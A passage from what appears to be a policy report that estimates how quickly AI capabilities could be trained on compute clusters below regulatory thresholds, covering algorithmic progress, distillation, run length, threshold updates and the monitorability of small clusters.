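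Hardware prices have since risen. At AIMultiple's H100 price for November 2026, the January run would cost $95. The widely quoted figure of $20 for reproducing GPT-2 is for a version with 124 million parameters, about a twelfth as many as the one in the table (Willison 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

### Starting from an existing model

Karpathy trained these models from scratch, but a developer who starts with published parameters can skip pre-training. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3 using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the approaches that succeed. If post-training made up 20% of R1's compute, as Erben and colleagues estimate, that stage took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP on top of V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴. At V3's pre-training speed, it would need about 310 H800s for 90 days, compared with 1,230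 for V3's pre-training. The real number of chips is probably higher, because the model has to write out long answers before it can learn from them.

Such a small addition can have a large effect. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual post-training techniques improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. For early reasoning models, the estimate is about 10-fold.

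Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Producing the training data needn't take much compute either. Generating 100 billion tokens with DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming two operations per active parameter for each token, which is 0.2% of the compute used to pre-train it. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the European Commission's rule does, would therefore add little to the total in such a case.

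Distillation can make progress look faster than it is, because most estimates leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by shrinking a larger model and training the smaller version on the original's outputs. Training Minitron 4B would have taken more compute without the larger model.

Whether to include distilled models therefore depends on the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves them out of its main estimate because that estimate is meant to relate a model's capability to the compute used in its own training run. MIRI includes them, arguing that later developers will usually have access to existing models. There are exceptions. For example, Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

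The lowest compute estimate applies only after someone has trained a stronger model and others can use its parameters or outputs. Distillation alone doesn't take a developer beyond the model it copies, so the first developer to reach a capability still needs a full training run, which a cluster threshold can cover. Anyone checking a threshold needs a separate estimate for later developers, based on the best models available to them.

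### Why prices per benchmark score are a poor guide

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of getting a given benchmark score from an AI model fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. This is the price users pay to run a finished model, not the cost of training one. Prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or competition lowers companies' profits. To remove those effects, the researchers looked only at models with published parameters, which any company can offer, and adjusted for hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about 3-fold a year.

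*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this 3-fold figure alongside Epoch AI's halving time of eight months and a guess of 4-fold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The similarity of the three rates is weak evidence about training, because the 3-fold figure measures how efficiently models run.

Running costs and training compute can move in opposite directions. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Training one with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth more, but the smaller model costs about a ninth as much to run per token. If the two had the same score, the price of running a model with that score could fall by almost 90% while the cluster needed to train it got larger.

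## Calculating when a run fits below a threshold

How long a threshold keeps covering a given capability depends on the speed of the cluster it allows and on how quickly training methods improve. The first step is to find the largest training run that a cluster just below the threshold can finish in a plausible time. The second is to work out how long better methods will take to shrink a concerning run to that size.

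### The largest run below each line

The identity gives the largest run if the threshold supplies the cluster's speed:

**largest run = threshold speed × utilisation × time**

For H100s working on 16-bit numbers, the 12 million TPP in the 2026 export rule equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A cluster with that capacity performs 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a day at 40% utilisation. The last column of the table is based on a run of 180 days, which is longer than the usual two to four months.

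| Cluster at the line | Format and utilisation | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | Largest run in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 8-bit, 50% | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 12 million TPP | 16-bit, 40% | 39 days | 13 months | 10.6 years | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 12 million TPP | 8-bit, 40% | 19 days | 6 months | 5.3 years | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁰ operations per second | 40%, in the format used to measure the speed | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

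The first row uses MIRI's own assumptions, which the notes published by If Anyone Builds It call realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, the 16 H100s would need five years instead of two to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

A cluster below the export rule's threshold can already train some large models. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 757 H800s, the most that stay within the threshold, would have finished pre-training DeepSeek-V3 in 147 days. But the same number of H100s would have taken 4.6 years to train Llama 3.1 405B.

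Executive Order 14110 set one reporting threshold for clusters and another for training runs, and the two don't match. A cluster exactly at its threshold could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for runs, in 29 days. In 145 days it could have trained Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A slower cluster could do the same with more time, so the order depended on developers reporting their runs. The cluster threshold is stricter if officials measure a cluster's speed in its fastest number format but the developer trains in 16-bit. A cluster of GB300s at the threshold would then take 174 days to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

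### The waiting time

Suppose a capability takes *F* FLOP to train today and better methods reduce that by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, it takes *F* ÷ *g*ᵗ. The run fits below the line once this equals the largest possible run, *R*, which gives

**t = ln(F ÷ R) ÷ ln(g)**

For a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now and a threshold of 12 million TPP, *F* ÷ *R* is 21.4, whose natural logarithm is 3.07. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, the waiting time is 3.07 ÷ 1.10, or 2.8 years. The next table gives the waiting time for other rates, including 10-fold a year, which seems a reasonable central estimate for developers who are catching up. The runs last 180 days and use the formats and utilisation from the first table (16-bit for 12 million TPP).

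| Line | 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 5.5 years | 3.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 12 million TPP | 2.8 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 0.75 years |
| 10²⁰ operations per second | Fits already | Fits already | Fits already | Fits already |

These are the earliest dates at which a developer could start the run. The finished model arrives about six months later.

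*F* has to be the compute needed today, which can be far less than the first developer used. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 after a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, a run to match it would have fitted below 12 million TPP after 1.9 years, in June 2026, five months before the export rule took effect. Someone who entered Meta's original figure today would wrongly conclude that a matching run would not fit below the threshold for almost two more years.

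The formula also works for limits not set by law, such as the size below which a cluster becomes hard to find. According to MIRI's notes, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, those with 10,000 probably are too, 1,000 chips is unclear, and the search is expected to become quite difficult below 100. A 180-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 16,200 H100s today. If the number of chips needed for the same capability falls 3-fold a year, it will drop below 1,000 after 2.5 years and below 100 after 4.6. If it falls 10-fold a year, this will take 1.2 and 2.2 years.

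### How duration, number format and utilisation move the date

Doubling the largest run that fits below the threshold brings the date forward by ln(2) ÷ ln(*g*) years. That is 7.6 months at 3-fold a year, 3.6 months at 10-fold and two months at 60-fold. The date moves by the same amount whether the doubling comes from a longer run, a shorter number format or better utilisation.

| Cluster at 12 million TPP | Largest run (FLOP) | Wait at 3-fold a year | Wait at 10-fold |
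|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit, 40%, 180 days | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 90 days instead of 180 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 365 days | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 20% utilisation | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 56% utilisation | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 8-bit | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| GB300s, 16-bit | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| GB300s, mainly 4-bit | 3.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.8–3.0 | 0.9–1.4 |
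| H100s, 8-bit, 56%, 365 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| H100s, 16-bit, 20%, 90 days | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 | 1.9 |

The 8-bit rows assume that a developer keeps the same utilisation when peak speed doubles, but DeepSeek's utilisation fell far short of that. At DeepSeek's measured speed, the largest run that fits in 180 days is 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the wait at 3-fold a year is 2.9 years, slightly longer than in the 16-bit case.

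In 16-bit training, newer chips delay the date, because 200 GB300s have only two-thirds of the 16-bit speed of 758 H100s, though both clusters total about 12 million TPP. Training mainly in 4-bit makes up some or all of the difference. The range in the table assumes that 4-bit training speeds up a run by a factor of 1.2 to 4.5, as in the earlier estimates for the Llama run.

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the wait ranges from 1.2 to 4.1 years depending on the hardware assumptions. That range is wider than the one in the base case, where the wait is 2.8 years at the slowest efficiency rate and 0.75 years at the fastest. A regulator who considers only algorithms could therefore miss half the uncertainty.

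### Price-performance has a separate timetable

The formula does not include the price of chips, which affects only how many organisations can afford a cluster at the threshold. The next table compares the two timetables, starting from the earlier estimate of $19 million for a B300 cluster of 12 million TPP and using Epoch AI's figure of 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, falling 3-fold a year | FLOP needed, falling 10-fold | Largest run below the line | Cost of a cluster at the line |
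|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | $19 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | $13 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | $8.6 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | $5.7 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²² | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | $3.9 million |

A B300 cluster reaches 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 180 days only if training in formats shorter than 16-bit is about 1.5 times as fast as training in 16-bit. That speedup is within the range above.

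If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the run first fits below the threshold when a cluster at the threshold costs about $6 million. If they improve 10-fold a year, it fits much sooner, when that cluster still costs about $11 million. Fast algorithmic progress would therefore let companies with substantial budgets train the model below the threshold before chips become cheap enough for smaller companies to do so. If a memory shortage froze chip prices for years, the run would fit on the same date, but fewer organisations could afford the cluster.

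After that date, both kinds of progress reduce the cost, because the run no longer needs a cluster as large as the threshold allows. At 3-fold a year, the cost of the required cluster falls about 4.5-fold a year and drops below $1 million four years from now. At 10-fold, it takes 2.2 years. Cheaper chips alone would take 7.4 years to bring a full 12-million-TPP cluster down to $1 million.

Faster chips do enter the formula if the rule counts chips, because a cluster can then get faster without exceeding the limit. The denominator becomes ln(*g* × *h*), where *h* is the yearly factor by which chips get faster. If *g* is 3 and *h* is 1.6, the rate for leading clusters, a limit of 758 chips would cover the capability for 2.0 years, compared with 2.8 years for a limit of 12 million TPP. For a limit in megawatts, *h* is the yearly factor by which computing per watt improves. If *h* is 1.34, a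 power limit that now allows the same largest run would cover the capability for 2.2 years.

### Which run is concerning

Every result so far depends on *F*, and no one can simply look up the right value. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who present MIRI's draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they choose conservative limits.

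The ban that Scher and colleagues propose on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP is already strict by current standards. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with published parameters, about 5 × 10²⁴. A cluster at the export rule's threshold, running in 16-bit at 40% utilisation, could do runs of those sizes in 154 and 193 days. Scher and colleagues also expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect.

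Heim and Koessler divide the options by their distance from the frontier. In mid-2024, they placed the frontier between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

- A threshold above the frontier covers only models whose abilities no one has seen yet. It burdens few companies but might miss risky models that already exist.
- A threshold at the frontier also covers the best current models, which may show early signs of danger. Heim and Koessler read the EU's AI Act this way.
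- A threshold below the frontier leaves a margin of safety, but also covers many models that turn out to be harmless.

They would base the choice on what finished systems can do, since post-training and added tools make a model more capable than pre-training alone. They also suggest regulators could allow about a factor of ten for future improvements of that kind. This divides *F* by ten in the waiting-time formula, which shortens the wait by 2.1 years at 3-fold a year and by one year at 10-fold.

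| FLOP needed now | Why a regulator might choose it | 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Limit in MIRI's draft | Fits already | Fits already | Fits already | Fits already |
| 10²⁵ | AI Act, or 10²⁶ with a tenfold margin | 0.7 years | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10²⁶ | Reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 | 2.8 years | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Size of the largest known run | 4.3 years | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

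The figures are for 12 million TPP in 16-bit, at 40% utilisation for 180 days.

A specific ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help, is a better starting point than a legal number, which is convenient but can hide the judgement behind it. A regulator can look for the smallest known run that produced the ability, rather than the first, and use its size as *F*, with a margin for better post-training. If the model was distilled from another, the result applies only to developers who can use the original model.

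For some abilities, a cluster threshold isn't the right tool. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and they doubt that compute predicts these tools' abilities well. The executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A cluster at the export rule's threshold could perform that much computation in under four days, and a cluster at MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would take 73 days.

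### A fixed capability and a moving frontier

A rule may instead aim to cover whatever the leading developers are training. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4-fold to 6-fold). Spending on training has grown 3.5-fold a year. If *F* rises with the frontier, the formula has no solution, because the leaders use better methods to train more capable models instead of smaller ones.

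Heim and Koessler's ranges show how quickly a definition of the frontier goes out of date. If the frontier rises 5-fold a year, it would have moved up about 40-fold between mid-2024 and late 2026, to between 4 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4, released in July 2025, would be near the bottom of that range.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues also found that the leading company-owned clusters became 2.7 times as fast each year between 2019 and early 2025, compared with 1.9 times for those owned by governments and universities. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is about 2,000 times the export rule's threshold and, at 16-bit precision, 15 times the executive order's. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

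Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the speed required for the largest training runs, assuming 40% utilisation. The comparison leaves out experiments, which use some of the spare capacity. At that ratio, a regulator who set a threshold at half the speed of the leading cluster, expecting to cover every frontier run, would have set it about five times too high.

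The speed needed for the largest runs grew 3.4-fold a year and their length 1.4-fold, so their total compute grew about 4.8-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's figure. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, and if their length stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute per run would grow 3.4-fold a year. The supply of chips could also slow growth. Sales of AI computing power rose about 6-fold in 2023 but have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies have been able to expand their computing power faster than total supply because others still hold much of it, and that this gets harder as the leaders' share rises.

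Today's frontier capabilities eventually fit below a fixed threshold, even as the frontier advances rapidly. If the compute needed to match a given model falls 10-fold a year, a run to match Grok 4 would fit below 12 million TPP in mid-2027. If it falls 3-fold a year, the run would fit in late 2029. If frontier runs grow 5-fold a year, the wait is longer for each successive year's frontier, by 0.7 years at the 10-fold rate and 1.5 years at the 3-fold rate.

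This waiting time also measures how long the largest developers have a capability before it spreads. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that governments need that time to prepare defences. The formula gives the waiting time only for developers who train their own model below the threshold, and the wait can end at once if the leading developer publishes its model's parameters.

### Very long runs are outdated before they finish

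According to the first table, a cluster of 12 million TPP could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 10.6 years. No sensible developer would start such a run, because someone who started later with better methods would finish first.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) models a developer who has to finish by a deadline and decides when to start. Starting later gives access to better hardware and methods but leaves less time to train. In this model, if the computing a budget buys grows at a continuous rate *r*, the best length for the run is 1 ÷ *r*.

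| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and methods | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, methods and budget | 6.5 months |
| The same, but the developer can add new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

These results use older estimates of progress, including one for algorithmic progress that comes from image recognition. Epoch AI has since updated the case in which both hardware and algorithms improve, using yearly gains of 3-fold in algorithmic efficiency and 1.35-fold in price-performance. The limit on run length is now 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If current trends continue, frontier runs will reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

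In the special case of a cluster held at a fixed speed, better hardware and a bigger budget can't make it faster, so the only reason to wait is better methods, and *r* is ln(*g*). The best run length is then 11 months if methods improve 3-fold a year, 5 months at 10-fold and 3 months at 60-fold. For the run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 3-fold a year, a developer would wait 2.2 years, train for 11 months and finish 3.1 years from now.

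With a 180-day run, the developer would finish after 3.3 years, so a regulator who assumes 180 days loses little accuracy. At 10-fold, the difference is less than a week. Assuming a run of several years would make the threshold look far too loose, since hardly anyone would have reason to train that long.

The model assumes that the training method is fixed at the start. A developer who can adopt improvements midway has less reason to delay starting, so its run may last longer. But Sevilla and colleagues note that hardware failures, software bugs and uncertainty about future progress favour shorter runs. Renting also favours shorter runs, because a renter can train briefly on many more chips just before the deadline. Such a run is more likely to exceed a cluster threshold than a long run on fewer chips.

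### Experiments use up some of the time

The formula assumes that one successful run uses the whole cluster. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final runs used less than half of the research and development compute at OpenAI and at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments at various scales used some of the rest.

If a developer had to do both its experiments and its final run within 180 days on one cluster at the threshold, and the final run got half of the computing, the largest possible run would fall to 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The wait to match the capability of a 10²⁶-FLOP run would rise from 2.8 to 3.4 years if the computing needed fell 3-fold a year, and from 1.3 to 1.6 years if it fell 10-fold. A developer could avoid most of this delay by doing the experiments earlier or on other small clusters.

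Copying a leading developer should reduce the number of experiments a company needs, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax devoted a larger share of its compute to final runs, as one would expect from a company that learns from others, but Z.ai did not. Epoch AI calls the result inconclusive because it had only three companies to compare. In a separate analysis, it says followers still need time to work out which methods succeed and then to train a new model, which might take another three months.

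All three companies develop a series of new models, so their research budgets cover more than reproducing one old capability. For a rule that must not miss a run, it is safer to leave experiments out of the calculation and treat the result as the earliest possible date.

### Efficiency trends may not last

The formula also assumes that *g* stays constant. At 60-fold a year, five years of progress would reduce a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to about 10¹⁷, which one H100 could finish in around five minutes. That result is not a sound basis for planning, because the 60-fold estimate describes catching up over a short period and is plausible at most for the first year or so. Small runs also seem to gain less from new methods than large ones, which makes any projection less reliable in its later years.

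Limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of investment in compute, because researchers need compute to discover and test better methods. If the model is right, a slowdown in frontier compute would also reduce *g*, and a given capability would take longer to fit below a fixed threshold. But the model assumes that software can't rapidly improve itself without more hardware, so it can't be used to judge how likely such improvement is.

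Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems able to do AI research could produce a rapid feedback loop, with large gains in months or a few years. Such a loop would raise *g*, perhaps suddenly. This risk is one reason their proposed agreement restricts research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

The timing of a change in *g* matters as much as its size. If the rate fell now from 3-fold a year to 1.7-fold, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the wait for the 10²⁶-FLOP capability would double to 5.6 years. If the same slowdown began two years from now, the wait would be 3.6 years. If the rate were instead 10-fold a year, a slowdown in two years would not affect the wait, because the run would have fitted below the threshold eight months earlier.

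## Keeping a threshold meaningful as hardware improves

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. Executive Order 14110 and the AI Act both left updates to officials, but neither contains a formula for setting the new number.

### Reasons to lower a threshold, and reasons to raise it

Better training methods are the main reason to lower a threshold, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The threshold in the 2026 export rule is 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s. If the compute needed fell 3-fold a year and the threshold fell with it, the threshold would be 1.3 million TPP, or 84 H100s, after two years. At 10-fold a year, it would be fewer than eight H100s after the same period.

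Heim and Koessler treat that pace as an upper limit. The threshold can fall more slowly, or even rise, if the risk from a given capability shrinks. This can happen if defenders gain more from the capability than attackers do, or if society gets better at coping with attacks. They also expect a cautiously set threshold to rise as regulators learn which models are harmless.

Heim and Koessler's other reason for raising a threshold is to spare the small developers that cheaper chips bring above it. They are writing about thresholds for training runs, but the argument also works for clusters. If price-performance improves 49% a year, Epoch AI's rate, a regulator would have to raise the 12 million TPP threshold about sevenfold in five years, to 88 million, to keep the price of a cluster at the threshold constant.

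Raising the threshold relieves small owners, but it also lets a given training run fit below the threshold sooner. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit below the rising threshold after 2.0 years, compared with 2.8 years for a fixed one. A regulator could instead keep the threshold fixed and ask less of small owners, for example a short registration in place of quarterly reports.

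### Schedules, formulas and technical bodies

A law could cut the threshold by a fixed factor every year. Owners could plan ahead, and supporters of the rule wouldn't have to win a new political argument for each cut. But legislators would have to choose the factor in advance. If they assumed 3-fold a year and the real rate was 10-fold, the threshold would be 11 times too high after two years. With the opposite mistake, it would be 11 times too low, and the law would cover many harmless clusters.

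Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. They worry that another such jump could come with little warning, and no schedule would allow for it.

Heim and Koessler describe an automatic alternative, setting the threshold at the compute used in the largest training run so far, or at a tenth of that. This suits a rule meant to cover the frontier. It would not work for a rule meant to cover models with a fixed level of capability, because the threshold would rise about 5-fold a year with the largest runs while the compute needed to match an existing model fell. It also depends on developers disclosing their largest runs. Heim and Koessler would still let regulators override the automatic threshold.

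A technical body can respond to new evidence if it reviews the threshold often enough. Heim and Koessler recommend a review at least every couple of months. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the cluster threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either country could veto the change.

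That veto protects both countries from an overreaching regulator, but it could also make an emergency cut useless. The draft gives owners 120 days after the agreement takes effect to move their clusters into monitored facilities. If owners of newly covered clusters got the same 120 days, a cut that both countries hadn't approved would lapse long before those owners had to comply.

The export rule gives officials some discretion to require a licence without changing the threshold. National Law Review reports that BIS can impose the requirement by informing a party that its chips present an unacceptable risk of ending up in a restricted data centre. This helps when nobody can establish how much computing power a customer receives, but not if the 12 million TPP threshold turns out to be too high.

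### Changing what the rule counts

A better unit can reduce the need for revisions, but it is hard to find one that works for both clusters and training runs. Scher and colleagues measure clusters in TPP, which counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. For training runs, they use the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the actual number of operations, so a 4-bit operation counts in full.

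The gap between the two measures grows as developers adopt shorter formats. At 50% utilisation, a cluster at the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents needs two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 8-bit numbers, but only one year in 4-bit. To keep the two-year margin, the technical body would have to halve the cluster threshold. Alternatively, an official list could assign each chip a value. Owners could then look up their chips instead of arguing about formats, but the body would need to update the list with every new generation.

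**A memory criterion** would cover some clusters that a speed limit misses, such as large groups of old chips, if exceeding either limit were enough. Requiring clusters to exceed both would loosen the rule. If a rule covered only clusters with more than 12 million TPP and more than 61 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 758 H100s, it would take 211 Rubin chips to exceed both limits. That is about 2.5 times the 86 needed to exceed the TPP limit alone, because Rubin chips have less memory relative to their speed than H100s.

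If exceeding either limit is enough for a cluster to be covered, adding a memory limit can only make the rule stricter. BIS's January 2026 policy on exports to China already combines a TPP limit and a memory-bandwidth limit in this way for individual chips. For clusters, the drawback is that a memory limit would also cover data centres that only run finished models, since they have a lot of memory too. Scher and colleagues leave memory out because they think it matters less than speed. That seems reasonable, since developers can move much of the training data out of the chips' own memory.

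**Adding up linked sites** has a stronger case, because developers have trained models across several locations. Under the draft agreement, chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work together. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Some distributed methods need about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and could run over slower links, but the chips would still count as one cluster because they are networked to work together. Being in the same place is enough, so three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are a cluster under the draft, whatever the speed of the links between them.

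Under the export rule, sites instead count together if they show signs of operating as one, which Katten lists as sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Ten sites that each provide 80 H100s to the same Chinese company would together exceed the threshold if they were linked in this way. Cloud providers routinely do all three for ordinary reasons, so an inspector can treat them as evidence that the sites operate as one, but not that they are being used for a training run.

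### Testing models instead of counting chips

Some critics would stop using compute as the trigger. ITIF, a US think tank, made this case to BIS in 2024 through the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*. The centre supported collecting information about the AI industry, but argued that a compute threshold can cover harmless models and miss capable ones trained with less compute. It proposed thresholds based on performance, which would change as capabilities and risks do. It also pointed out that the US AI Safety Institute, which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department, had already drafted guidelines that assess models by what they can do.

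The usual reply is that developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance but learn its capabilities only after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* makes this argument, though it agrees that a limit on capabilities would be ideal. Heim and Koessler add that tests can miss abilities, because small changes in a question's wording can change the answer and it is hard to prove that a model can't do something. They would keep compute as the first filter and use tests to help decide what safety measures the models it selects need.

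A performance threshold can replace a limit on training runs but not a duty to report hardware, because a cluster has no capabilities to test until someone trains a model on it. The centre's criticism still matters for setting the cluster threshold. If a model trained on a cluster below the threshold passes a test for a dangerous ability, the threshold is too high for that ability. The draft agreement provides for tests of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would show how capable permitted runs had become.

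### Why MIRI chose 16 H100-equivalents

MIRI wanted to spare hobbyists while making a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP impractically slow. It also judged that any training 16 H100s could complete in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk if governments restrict research into better algorithms.

The weakest part of the choice is enforcement. Sixteen chips is far below the 100 at which MIRI expects clusters to become quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that a cluster this small "probably isn't reliably monitorable" and gave monitorability little weight. It hopes someone might notice a run that went on for two years.

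The number of possible hiding places grows quickly as the threshold falls. Buyers had probably acquired more than a million H100s by mid-2024, and a million could form about 1,300 clusters of 758 chips or 62,500 clusters of 16. Most H100s are in large data centres, so the real numbers are much smaller. For comparison, Scher and colleagues put the number of declared nuclear facilities under international monitoring at just over 700.

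Inspectors looking for small clusters would depend more on records and people than on satellites or power meters. Scher and colleagues suggest using sales records, interviewing technicians who build data centres, and protecting whistleblowers. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* that chip makers report large purchases and that owners of large clusters report significant resales. Resale reports would be especially useful for tracing older chips.

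Chips that report their own location could eventually make small clusters easier to find. Chaudhry thinks much current hardware could already support a general location check. Scher and colleagues are more cautious, and cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that can withstand a government secretly trying to cheat. The two views are compatible, because a check that works for an honest owner may fail against a skilled opponent.

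Declarations could also start with clusters that are easy to find. If Anyone Builds It describes a version in which owners would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. The staggered deadlines would give intelligence services time to prepare, but would also give governments more time to hide chips. As a precedent, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

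### The objection that 16 is too strict

In a public comment on the proposal, one reader calculated that 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match the largest known training run, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Since runs of that size hadn't caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested that it would be enough if a cluster at the threshold needed 50 years to match one. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, the reader arrived at a threshold of about 64 H100s.

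MIRI's researchers replied that their limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, not 5 × 10²⁶, and that this explains most of the disagreement. They also recommended calculating with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the H100's speed and by itself reduces the reader's answer from 64 H100s to 32, only twice MIRI's threshold. Sixty-four H100s could complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP in six months.

The reply shows that the cluster threshold fits the limit on training runs, but it doesn't show that the limit has to be so low. MIRI would set the limit well below today's frontier as a precaution, because the dangerous scale is unknown. Someone who gives more weight to the safety record of existing models can reasonably prefer a higher limit.

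The reader's tenfold allowance for algorithms is harder to defend. Algorithmic progress of 3-fold a year would use it up in about two years, not 50. The allowance makes sense only if restrictions on research are extremely effective.

Another commenter thought it possible that a superintelligent system would take only 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which one H100 at peak speed could perform in 28 hours. In that case no one could enforce a cluster threshold, and the choice between 16 and 64 wouldn't matter.

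### The squeeze from both sides

MIRI is willing to lower its threshold to 8 H100-equivalents, the size of one standard server. That would offset less than eight months of algorithmic progress at a rate of threefold a year. Scher and colleagues accept that the cluster size worth monitoring would keep shrinking threefold a year unless something slowed that progress.

The next table shows how many chips are needed to reach a threshold that is adjusted as hardware improves. It gives the number first for today's hardware and then for consumer cards that improve 33% a year, the middle rate in the earlier projections.

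| Years from now | Threshold (TPP) | H100s | RTX 5090s | Top consumer cards of that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 253,440 | 16 | 38 | 38 |
| 1 | 84,480 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | 28,160 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 9,387 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The gap between the threshold and consumer hardware narrows mostly because the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Even if consumer cards stopped improving, two RTX 5090s would reach the lowered threshold in three years. If the threshold stayed at 253,440 TPP, better cards would still bring more ordinary owners above it, as the earlier projections showed, and it would no longer cover the training runs it was meant to prevent.

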